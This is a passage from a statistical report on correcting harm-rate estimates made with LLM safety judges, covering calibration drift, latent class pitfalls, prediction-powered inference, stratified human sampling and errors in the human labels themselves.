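Here ΔSe and ΔSp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the target minus those on the calibration sample, and J is calculated from the calibration sample. In the example, specificity is 1.8 points lower on the target, which adds 2.0 points to the estimate.

The same thing can happen when the outputs are identical but the weights differ. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers platforms that measure prohibited content as a share of views rather than posts. Suppose a tenth of posts receive half of all views, and the judge's specificity is 95% on those posts and 99% on the rest. Its average specificity is 98.6% over posts but 97% over views. If 1% of views are of harmful posts and the judge catches 90% of those views, a correction using the specificity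 from an ordinary sample of posts would estimate the harmful share of views at 2.8% instead of 1%.

### How much do error rates vary?

Doctors have known about this problem since 1978 and call it the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

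They also give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on obviously harmful and obviously harmless outputs could overestimate its accuracy in the same way. With the same figures and a true harm rate of 1%, the raw rate would be 8.6%, and correcting it with the 97% figures would give 6.0%.

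LLM judges also wrongly flag some kinds of content more often than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that even models with fairly balanced errors wrongly flagged more content on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, than on a set of chatbot conversations. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on conversations with AI companions, and some labeled harmless role-play as physical aggression. Mistral-medium-3 wrongly flagged 417 of the 465 safe conversations.

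Judges may miss more harm when it doesn't sound violent. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), every judge rated fewer than 10% of queries about violence as safe, but the judges generally rated most of the risky queries in regulated fields such as finance as safe. Some of those queries may have been safe, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that the judges missed more harm in those fields.

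### When the judges find the wrong category

In the Dawid-Skene method, the analyst calls one of the two hidden groups, or latent classes, "harmful", but the calculation doesn't use a definition of harm.

Suppose 5% of outputs sound harmful. Every judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent of each other. Only 1% of outputs are truly harmful, and four-fifths of those sound harmful. The Dawid-Skene method would estimate a harm rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These figures are correct for "sounds harmful". Measured against real harm, each judge has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 95%, and only 16% of the outputs in the method's "harmful" group are harmful.

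Adding judges or allowing for correlation between them would not correct the error. The judges' labels are independent once we know whether an output sounds harmful, so the model passes every test of fit, however many judges we use. The error would also affect comparisons over time. If a developer trained the system to use calmer language, so that only 2% of outputs sounded harmful, the estimated harm rate would fall from 5% to 2% even if the true rate stayed at 1%.

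Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, make this criticism of the same model in medicine. The model estimates how well tests detect a disease that nobody has defined. They applied it to three hearing tests on 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but the true figure was 42%. By their formulas, it would estimate the first test's sensitivity at about 84% and its specificity at about 87%, when the true figures were 66% and 60%. Diagnosing anyone who failed at least two tests, as the model's results suggested, would have missed 30% of people with impaired hearing and wrongly diagnosed 42% of those without it.

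The published version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Janes and Pepe, 2007) concludes that analysts must justify their assumptions partly with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For a harm rate, this means someone has to compare the estimated group with a written definition of harm.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a related result for numerical scores. In its model, each judge's score is a mixture of the output's true quality and a surface feature, both with the same normal distribution. Swapping the two leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no number of scores is enough to tell which is which.

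To correct for this, they rewrite some outputs to change the surface feature, for example by shortening them without removing any claims, and have the same judges score both versions. The method then gives less weight to score patterns that change with the rewriting. It beat the other methods on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was CivilComments, where the task is to judge whether comments are toxic. It was right 73.9% of the time there, compared with 74.7% for one of Zhao and colleagues' methods.

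Rewriting can only test features that someone has thought of, and the rewrite must not change whether the output is harmful. Meeting that condition is possible for length or formatting but much harder for fiction, because removing the story around a threat may turn it into a real one.

### What does "near chance" mean?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that judges' accuracy on harmful content varies with what they grade. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, using five prompting methods: asking directly and four methods designed to get past a model's safeguards. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared four safety judges with the human ratings on 2,746 responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model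 and prompting method.

Accuracy depended on all three factors:

- **Model graded.** On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of the time for the larger Gemma-27-B.
- **Prompting condition.** On Llama's responses, the judge JailJudge ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the condition. Guessing would give 50%.
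- **Topic.** Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests by their accuracy on the same data.

The effect of the condition also depended on the model. Direct requests were among the hardest conditions to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so one adjustment per model and one per condition would not describe the errors.

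The paper's summary that the judges did little better than a coin flip describes their performance on a highly selected set of responses. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first screened all the responses, and people rated only those it flagged. A harmless response therefore entered the data only if StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged it, and other judges are likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 2% of harmless outputs, and 90% of their false flags fall on the same outputs. The second judge's specificity is then 98% across all harmless outputs but only 10% among those the first judge flags. If the second judge also catches 90% of the harmful outputs that the first flags, its accuracy on a set of flagged outputs split evenly between harmful and harmless is 50%, no better than chance.

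The study therefore contains a lot of information about false flags and little about missed harm. Nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so its sensitivity is unknown. The other judges' sensitivity is known only for harmful responses that StrongREJECT flagged, which may be easier to recognize. None of these error rates is suitable for correcting harm estimates for ordinary traffic.

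The paper appears to have swapped its percentages for harmful and harmless responses. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Harmful responses are also likely to be the minority because the paper reports that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises, and the balanced set's size of 2,746 is slightly less than twice 1,437. The introduction gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. If the counts are right, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.

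Multiplying each method's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct removes false flags but doesn't add the harm that the judge missed, so the result is a lower limit on the true rate. In one comparison, the method with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

The accuracy of at least three of the four judges also fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that the other three judges all got wrong. This drop could reflect a misleading cue that the judges share, but judges that flag nearly everything would produce it without one. For example, four judges with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 20% and independent errors would each be right 55% of the time. Almost every response that three of them got wrong would be harmless, and the fourth would be right on only about 20% of those.

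### Reusing one calibration for several models

Reusing one calibration for many models saves labels, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Fiedler tested this on the MMLU-Pro exam questions mentioned earlier, estimating the share of correct answers instead of the harm rate. Two judges graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one.

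In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, mostly because its sensitivity differed. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma's.

| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, biology | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
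| Corrected, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but the raw labels showed it as much less accurate, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but J was so close to zero that the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

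The bias formula explains why the correction made things worse. It divides the difference in error rates by J, which was only 0.38 even on Qwen's answers. For Gemma, the formula predicts an underestimate of about 46 points, and the actual underestimate was 52. The estimated rate of a rare harm would be even more sensitive to differences in specificity. The judge's specificity was 4.7 points lower on Gemma's answers, which could be chance, but a real difference of that size would add 12 points to the estimate.

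Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. A large difference is a good reason not to share a calibration between models, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues for comparing a model before and after a change. Any bias in the judge cancels in such a comparison if it stays the same. As evidence, the paper reports that two samples from the same model showed no difference. But two samples from one model contain the same mix of content, so this test can't show whether the biases stay the same when the model changes.

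In the fiction example, suppose a new version cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1% but writes more fiction, 30% of outputs instead of 10%. The raw rate would rise from 3.7% to 4.6%, so the new version would look more harmful.

### Correcting within each kind of content

The simplest remedy is to divide the outputs into kinds, called strata, and correct the harm rate for each separately. For ordinary text, the corrected rate is (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89 = 1%. For fiction, it is (0.108 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1%. Weighting these rates by the target's mix of ordinary text and fiction gives the true overall rate of 1%.

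Stratifying makes the estimate less precise because some strata have few checked labels. If the calibration sample contains 900 harmless ordinary outputs and 100 harmless stories, the standard error from estimating specificity is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the pooled correction. Evaluators can regain most of the lost precision by checking more of the content that is difficult to grade. With 410 ordinary outputs and 590 stories, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

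Stratification can't correct for differences within a stratum. Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% on first-person violent fiction and 95% on other violent fiction, but the evaluator records only "fiction". First-person stories make up one-third of the fiction in the calibration sample and two-thirds in the target. The judge's average specificity on fiction in the calibration sample is still 90%, so the stratified estimate is 2.9%. This is closer than the 4.7% from a pooled correction but still almost three times the true rate.

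### Modeling error rates with measured features

Evaluators can't make a separate stratum for every combination of topic, language, length and style. They can instead fit a regression that predicts the judge's error rates from those features, which statisticians call covariates. With checked labels, a logistic regression on the harmless outputs estimates Sp(z), the specificity for an output with features z, and another on the harmful outputs estimates Se(z). Each target output then contributes

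[flag − (1 − Sp(z))]/J(z)

where "flag" is 1 or 0, and the average of these contributions is the harm rate. In the example, a flagged story adds 1.125 and an unflagged one subtracts 0.125. With one feature that has two values, this is the same as stratification. With many features, the regression saves labels by assuming that their effects combine in a simple way, which the interactions in *A Coin Flip for Safety* give some reason to doubt.

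*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) shows that a similar model can work without any true labels. One equation predicts the true category from some features, and two others predict the sensitivity and specificity. As with Dawid-Skene, the analyst must assume that J is positive. In 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 people, the true rate averaged 64.7% and the raw rate 59.1%. Two versions of the method came within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate on average.

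The method relies on how the share of flagged outputs changes as one feature makes harm steadily more likely. This curve starts near the false-flag rate, rises, and levels off near the sensitivity. When harm is rare everywhere, the analyst sees only the bottom of the curve, where halving J and doubling every harm rate barely changes it, so the analyst can't tell from the labels which set of values is right. Even in the simulations, where both categories were common, one version's estimate of how a feature affected specificity was off by more than 30%.

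Neither kind of regression can adjust for a feature that nobody has measured. Without true labels, false flags caused by an unmeasured cue may be counted as harm. Measured features can also be unreliable, since evaluators would probably use another language model to decide which outputs are fiction, and that model will make mistakes too.

### Calibrating for each model and period

Evaluators don't need to identify the features that cause the judge's errors if they label a new calibration sample for each model and repeat this over time. If the judge misgrades Gemma's answers for some unknown reason, the error rates estimated from labeled Gemma answers will include that effect.

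*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) shows the value of calibrating a judge on the kind of content it will grade. It tested adjustments to LLM judges' confidence estimates in 448 transfers from one subject area to another. Adjustments fitted on the original area made the estimates worse in 55% of cases and slightly worse on average, while adjustments fitted on the new area clearly improved them. The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two areas poorly predicted whether an adjustment would help.

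New labels can't fix a judge that doesn't respond to the quality being measured. *Who Drifted* (2026) calibrated a cheap judge against a stronger one on 600 items and tested the result on the next 600. The average bias almost disappeared on every criterion, but on verbosity the cheap judge's scores contained almost no information about the stronger judge's, so calibration gave every item a score close to the average.

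The main drawback is that evaluators may need thousands of checked harmless outputs for each model and period. The correction also becomes wrong again if an unmeasured kind of content becomes more common within a period, after the calibration sample is taken. Fiedler notes that comparing J between models would not detect this. Checking a fresh random sample from the target would avoid the problem.

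### Reporting a range

When evaluators don't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the target data, they can set a plausible range for each and report the range of harm rates that results. The lowest harm rate comes from the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity, and the highest comes from the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity.

In the fiction example, the raw rate was 4.56%. If specificity is between 96% and 97% and sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, the harm rate must be between 0.6% and 2.0%. If the evaluator knows only that specificity is between 90% (its value for fiction) and 99% (its value for ordinary text), the harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.0%, even with sensitivity fixed at 90%. That range is wide, but it includes the true rate, unlike the interval around 3.0%.

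*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the range can be narrower when sensitivity and specificity are linked. For example, if difficult content lowers both together, the lowest specificity can't occur with the highest sensitivity, and the first range above shrinks to between 0.7% and 1.7%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) advises against assuming a range for the share of positive results that are correct, because that share depends on how common the disease is, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

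Using a range of specificities can allow for an unmeasured feature if the range is wide enough, which the other remedies can't do. But evaluators usually base the range on content they have already checked. If the target consisted entirely of first-person violent fiction, on which the judge's specificity was 80%, and the true harm rate was 1%, the raw rate would be 20.7%. A specificity range of 90% to 99% would then give an estimated harm rate between 13% and 22%.

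## Can a random sample of human labels protect the estimate from any pattern of judge error?

Yes, a random sample protects the estimate from bias due to any pattern of judge error, if evaluators draw it from the outputs whose harm rate they want to know. The judge's average error in the sample then estimates its average error on all the outputs, whether the errors come from fiction, a cue that every judge shares, or a cause nobody has thought of. But when harm is rare, the estimate may be too imprecise to use because a random sample contains few harmful outputs.

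### Correcting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI). For a simple average, PPI is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

Suppose the judge labels N outputs and people check a random sample of m outputs from the same population. Let f be the judge's label and y the human label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated harm rate is

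π = (1/N)·Σf + (1/m)·Σ(y − f)

The first sum covers all the judged outputs and the second covers only the checked ones. In the example with a 1% harm rate, the judge flags 2.88% of outputs. Among 1,000 randomly checked outputs, we expect about 20 false flags and one miss, so the judge's count is about 19 too high, or 1.88 percentage points before rounding. Subtracting this from 2.88% gives 1%.

This estimate is unbiased because the first term averages p, the judge's raw rate, and the second averages π − p, so their sum averages π. This doesn't depend on the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so the estimate stays unbiased even if they vary with the content.

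In the earlier example with violent fiction, the corrected rate was 3.0% instead of 1% because the calibration sample contained too little fiction. A random sample of the target would contain about 30% fiction, like the target. The judge's net error in the sample would average 3.56 points, and subtracting that from the raw rate of 4.56% gives 1%.

The sample must come from the target, because PPI, unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, is biased if the sample and the target have different harm rates. Evaluators must also choose the judge and its prompt before they use the sample. If they rewrite the prompt until the judge agrees with the human labels, the judge's average error will be smaller in the sample than in the rest of the target.

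### Why a correct estimate can still be a poor one

PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which we can write as

Var = p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − π)²]/m

Here d is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. With human labels alone, the variance is π(1 − π)/m. In the example, d is 2.08% and π(1 − π) is 0.99%, so even with unlimited judge labels, PPI has about twice the variance of human labels alone. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90%, PPI has lower variance than human labels alone only if the false-flag rate is below about 0.9 times the harm rate.

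PPI adds noise because it treats every extra flag as an extra harmful output. Suppose the sample of 1,000 contains, by chance, 39 flagged outputs when 29 were expected. PPI lowers the estimated number of harmful outputs in the sample by ten to compensate. But 31% of this judge's flags are correct, so the sample probably contains only about three extra harmful outputs.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adjusting for only part of the difference:

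π = (human rate in sample) + λ·(raw rate overall − raw rate in sample)

The formula ignores the judge when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. With many judged outputs, the best λ is the probability that a flagged output is harmful minus the probability that an unflagged one is. That is 0.31 in the example. Any λ chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate. In practice, evaluators estimate λ from the sample, which makes little difference if the sample is large but may matter if it contains only a few harmful outputs.

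The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, with 20,000 random human labels and unlimited judge labels. The true harm rate is 1%, and both judges have a sensitivity of 90%.

| Method | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| PPI | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| PPI++ | 0.060 | 0.031 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds generally among the three methods that use the judge. PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J, and the best-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Fitting the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood achieves the same variance as the best-tuned PPI++. The proof assumes binary labels, a calibration sample drawn at random from the same population, and large samples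 both with and without human labels.

Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of harmful outputs in the human-labeled sample, which is already an unbiased estimate of the harm rate.

In simulations with 2,000 outputs and true rates from 10% to 90%, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

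Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots. They used a random 10% of the human votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, and labels from one of two judges, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for PPI and 76–96 for Rogan-Gladen. The study didn't compare these with intervals from the human votes alone, but by the usual formula those would be 24–26 points wide, so the judges appear to have added no precision. This isn't surprising, since the judges' estimated J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

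PPI++ needs new human labels for each model, which takes more labeling than reusing a calibration sample but avoids the errors that reuse can cause. When Fiedler simulated a judge whose J was 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on another, the PPI++ comparison of the two models stayed fairly stable.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge often can't save more than half of the human labels. They measure the saving by how many times larger a random human-labeled sample would have to be to give the same precision without the judge. For any unbiased method, this factor is at most

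1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The result applies when both labels are binary, people check a uniform random sample, and the method uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts.

The limit of two follows from one more condition. Let b be the share of responses that are good (for our purposes, harmless), and let A be the share on which the judge agrees with people. If

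0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two. In a test of factual questions, this describes a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. For harm, it means that the judge's error rate is at least as high as the harm rate.

A judge can easily meet that condition while agreeing with people on nearly all outputs. The example judge agrees with people on 97.9% of outputs, but the limit still applies because 99% of outputs are harmless. Its ρ² is 0.27 and its factor is 1.38, so 20,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 27,500 human labels alone. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge would have to agree with people more than 99.9% of the time to avoid the limit.

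More accurate judges can save more human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most one, PPI++ can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. The judge with a specificity of 99.9% is wrong on 0.2% of outputs, which is a fifth of the harm rate, so ε is 0.2 and the limit is about ten. The actual factor for this judge is 5.2.

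However, high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. For every agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, some combination of harm rate and error rates makes the judge's labels useless, even if the judge's raw harm rate is exactly right.

In tests on the exam benchmark MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the factor for binary labels exceeded two only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped a little. The models are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions. Evaluators can avoid the theorem's limit by choosing which outputs to check instead of sampling them uniformly.

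### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs separately

Suppose the example judge labels 100,000 outputs, and people check 500 randomly chosen flagged outputs and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 2,880 | 97,120 |
| Truly harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Checked | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful outputs expected among those checked | 156 | 0.5 |
| Outputs that each checked output represents | 5.8 | 194 |
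| Standard error, in percentage points | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The estimated harm rate is the share of outputs flagged times the share of those that people find harmful, plus the same product for unflagged outputs. On average it is 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%. As before, the estimate is unbiased because each group's sample is random.

The combined standard error is 0.15 points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 labels from a uniform random sample and 0.27 for PPI++ with those same labels. Reaching 0.15 with human labels alone would take about 4,300 random labels. The reduction in labels is more than twofold because the limit above applies only to uniform sampling.

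Missed harm accounts for about 84% of the variance, although it is only a tenth of all harm. Each harmful output found in the unflagged sample adds 194 to the estimated number of harmful outputs and 0.19 points to the estimated rate, while each one found in the flagged sample adds only 0.006 points.

About 60% of the time, the unflagged sample will contain no harmful outputs. The estimate is then about 0.9%, and the usual standard error formula treats missed harm as exactly zero. But if 0.6% of unflagged outputs were harmful, a sample of 500 would still contain none 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on missed harm is therefore 0.58 points, which would bring the total to almost 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1 points, people would have to check about 2,900 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, but with this judge they should expect to find three.

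The best split of 1,000 labels, about 300 flagged and 700 unflagged, lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14 points.

### Unequal sampling probabilities

Evaluators can look for missed harm more efficiently if they know roughly where it is. Suppose a second judge marks 5,000 unflagged outputs as borderline, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. Checking 250 borderline outputs and 250 of the other 92,120 unflagged outputs would cut the standard error due to missed harm from 0.14 to 0.09 points.

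The drawback is less protection against harm that nobody suspects. If 250 of the other outputs were checked and none were harmful, there could still be up to 1.1 points of harm among those other outputs, almost twice the upper limit from the simple sample of 500.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give a general method for unequal sampling, called design-based supervised learning. A model first predicts the probability g that people would label an output harmful, using the judge's label and any other features. Each output then gets the value

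g + (R/s)·(y − g)

where R is 1 if people checked the output and 0 if they didn't, and s is the probability with which evaluators chose to check it. The harm rate is the average of these values.

In the example, evaluators check unflagged outputs with a probability of about 1 in 194, and g is about 0.001. An unchecked output counts as 0.001, a checked harmless one as −0.19, and a checked harmful one as 194. Because R/s averages one, the predictions cancel and the average of these values is the true rate, even if the predictions are badly wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, evaluators divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

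The method requires every output to have a known, nonzero probability of being sampled for human labeling. If people check only flagged outputs, or only conversations that users reported, evaluators can't tell from the data how much harm the rest contains. Egami and colleagues also exclude cases where the target documents aren't available when people do the labeling, so a sample of this month's outputs can't protect an estimate for next month's.

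The method was designed for social scientists who use language models to label text and then run regressions on the labels. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The method's intervals contained it at the intended 95% rate.

### Severity levels

With ordinal labels, evaluators can estimate the share of outputs at or above each level separately. For "moderate or worse", they recode every judge and human label as 1 if it is moderate or severe and 0 otherwise, then apply PPI or PPI++. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate medians and other quantiles the same way, by correcting the share of values at or below each possible cutoff.

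The table applies this to the four-category rater from the start of the report, with 10,000 random human labels and unlimited rater labels. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Level | True share | Raw share | Error, human labels alone | Error, PPI | Error, PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild or worse | 10% | 12.8% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Moderate or worse | 2% | 2.62% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
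| Severe | 0.2% | 0.36% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.033 |

This method doesn't invert a misclassification matrix, so a few stray labels in a large category can't distort the estimate for a small one as badly as they did earlier. It also assumes nothing about the shape of a latent scale. But PPI gives no gain for severe harm, because the rater's mistakes about severity are about as common as severe outputs. PPI++ does help, but its standard error for severe harm is still a sixth of the severe rate, whereas its standard error for mild or worse harm is less than a fiftieth of that rate.

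If evaluators tune a separate λ for each category, the estimated shares may not add up to 100%. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) therefore uses one λ for all categories. Estimating the share at or above each severity level also avoids this problem, because subtracting neighboring estimates gives category shares that always add up to 100%. In small samples, though, the estimate for "severe" could exceed the one for "moderate or worse", which would make the moderate share negative.

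### Testing whether harm is below a limit

A developer may only need to know whether the harm rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, which uses human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. The test assumes binary labels, a judge with a positive J, and independent random samples of the same model's outputs for the human labelers and the judge.

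If the harm rate were at the limit L, the judge would flag a share (1 − Sp) + J·L of outputs. The test certifies the model only if the raw rate is below that share by a margin, which is larger when there are fewer human labels. A margin of 1.645 standard errors gives a 5% risk of certifying a model whose harm rate is at the limit.

Suppose the limit is 2% and the true rate is 1%. People check 1,000 random outputs and the example judge labels 100,000. At the limit, the judge would flag 3.76% of outputs. The margin is about 0.79 percentage points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 2.97%. The judge is expected to flag 2.88%, just under that threshold. Because the estimated error rates vary from sample to sample, the developer would certify this model only about 58% of the time. With the 1,000 human labels alone, that figure would be about 80%.

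Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge makes a large-sample test more powerful:

J² > [L²·Se(1 − Se)/π + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − π)] / [π(1 − π)]

Here the right side is about 2.3. J² is 0.77 for this judge and can't exceed one, so the judge doesn't help. With a specificity of 99.9%, the right side would be 0.46 and J² would be 0.81, so the judge would help.

Feng and colleagues describe their 5% error limit as guaranteed in finite samples, but their theorem adds a remainder that shrinks only with more judge labels and more human-labeled outputs, both harmful and harmless. With ten harmful outputs in the sample, the actual risk of error could differ noticeably from 5%. They acknowledge that their approximation may be less accurate for rare failures.

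In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, their test kept the risk of false certification near 5%. Tests based on PPI were usually better at recognizing safe models. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows how the judge's errors affect the result, which helps in choosing a judge. They also found that their test would beat all the practical methods if the judge's error rates were known exactly, so better knowledge of those rates would be valuable.

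### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to use such knowledge in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method restricts the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate to set ranges, then finds the values of those two rates and the harm rate that make the human and judge labels most probable. Without the ranges, it would be the maximum likelihood method that matches PPI++ in large samples.

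The method sets the range for each error rate by calculating a 75% credible interval from the human-labeled sample. The interval narrows as the number of labels grows. These ranges keep the fitted error rates plausible when labels are scarce, but they also introduce some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true value. The method can therefore exceed Dorner and colleagues' limit on precision, which applies only to unbiased methods.

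Shen and colleagues analyze the simpler case in which evaluators fix both error rates at single values. Correct values make the estimate more precise than the unconstrained one, but wrong values introduce a bias that collecting more outputs does not remove. A constrained estimate with wrong values can therefore be more accurate than the unconstrained one in small samples but less accurate in large ones.

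When harm is rare, most of the bias comes from error in the false-flag rate. At a harm rate of 1%, an error in the false-flag rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. If evaluators set the example judge's false-flag rate at 1.5% instead of 2% and judge labels greatly outnumber human ones, the estimated harm rate rises by almost 0.6 percentage points.

In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. In terms of the typical error, these reductions are only about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

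The theory doesn't cover the method exactly as Shen and colleagues used it, because they took the ranges from the same human labels they used in the fit. The method also handles only two categories so far and, like the others in this section, treats the human labels as correct.

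## What if the human labels are themselves wrong or disputed?

A correction based on human labels estimates the share of outputs that people would call harmful, which is the true harm rate only if people are right. Suppose people catch every harmful output but also label 1% of harmless outputs harmful (a specificity of 99%). If the true rate is 1%, they would correctly label that 1% of outputs harmful and wrongly label another 0.99%, so the corrected rate would be about 2.0%. Labeling more outputs would narrow the interval around 2.0% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

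Every method that treats human labels as true and draws its calibration sample at random from the target population estimates the human rate, meaning the share of outputs that human labelers would mark as harmful, even if those labels are wrong. In prediction-powered inference, the judge's labels cancel on average, which leaves the human rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction measures the judge's errors against the human labels, so solving for the harm rate also gives the human rate.

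As with a judge, people's false flags matter much more than their misses when harm is rare. If the true rate were 1%, people who missed 20% of harm but never flagged a harmless output would give an estimate of 0.8%. If the true rate of severe harm were 0.1% and people wrongly flagged 1% of the other outputs as severe (a specificity of 99%), the estimate would be about 1.1%, eleven times too high.

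Evaluators can remove many of these false flags by asking experts to review the outputs that people flagged. In a random sample of 20,000 outputs, people would flag about 398, of which 198 would be harmless. If the experts confirmed all the harmful outputs and wrongly confirmed a tenth of the harmless ones, the estimate would fall to 1.1%. If they wrongly confirmed half of the harmless ones, it would be 1.5%.

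### How wrong labels change a judge's apparent accuracy

Suppose the same people check the example judge. The measured error rates depend on how many of the people's false flags the judge repeats.

| | True value | Overlap by chance only | Judge repeats half | Judge repeats all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 46% | 70% | 95% |
| Judge's specificity | 98% | 98% | 98.5% | 99% |
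| Corrected harm rate | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

People flag 1,990 of 100,000 outputs as harmful, but 990 of those are harmless. If the judge's errors are independent of people's, it correctly passes nearly all of those 990, but the evaluator counts each pass as missed harm, so a good judge looks poor. If the judge repeats all of the people's false flags, the evaluator counts those 990 mistakes as correct detections and overrates the judge.

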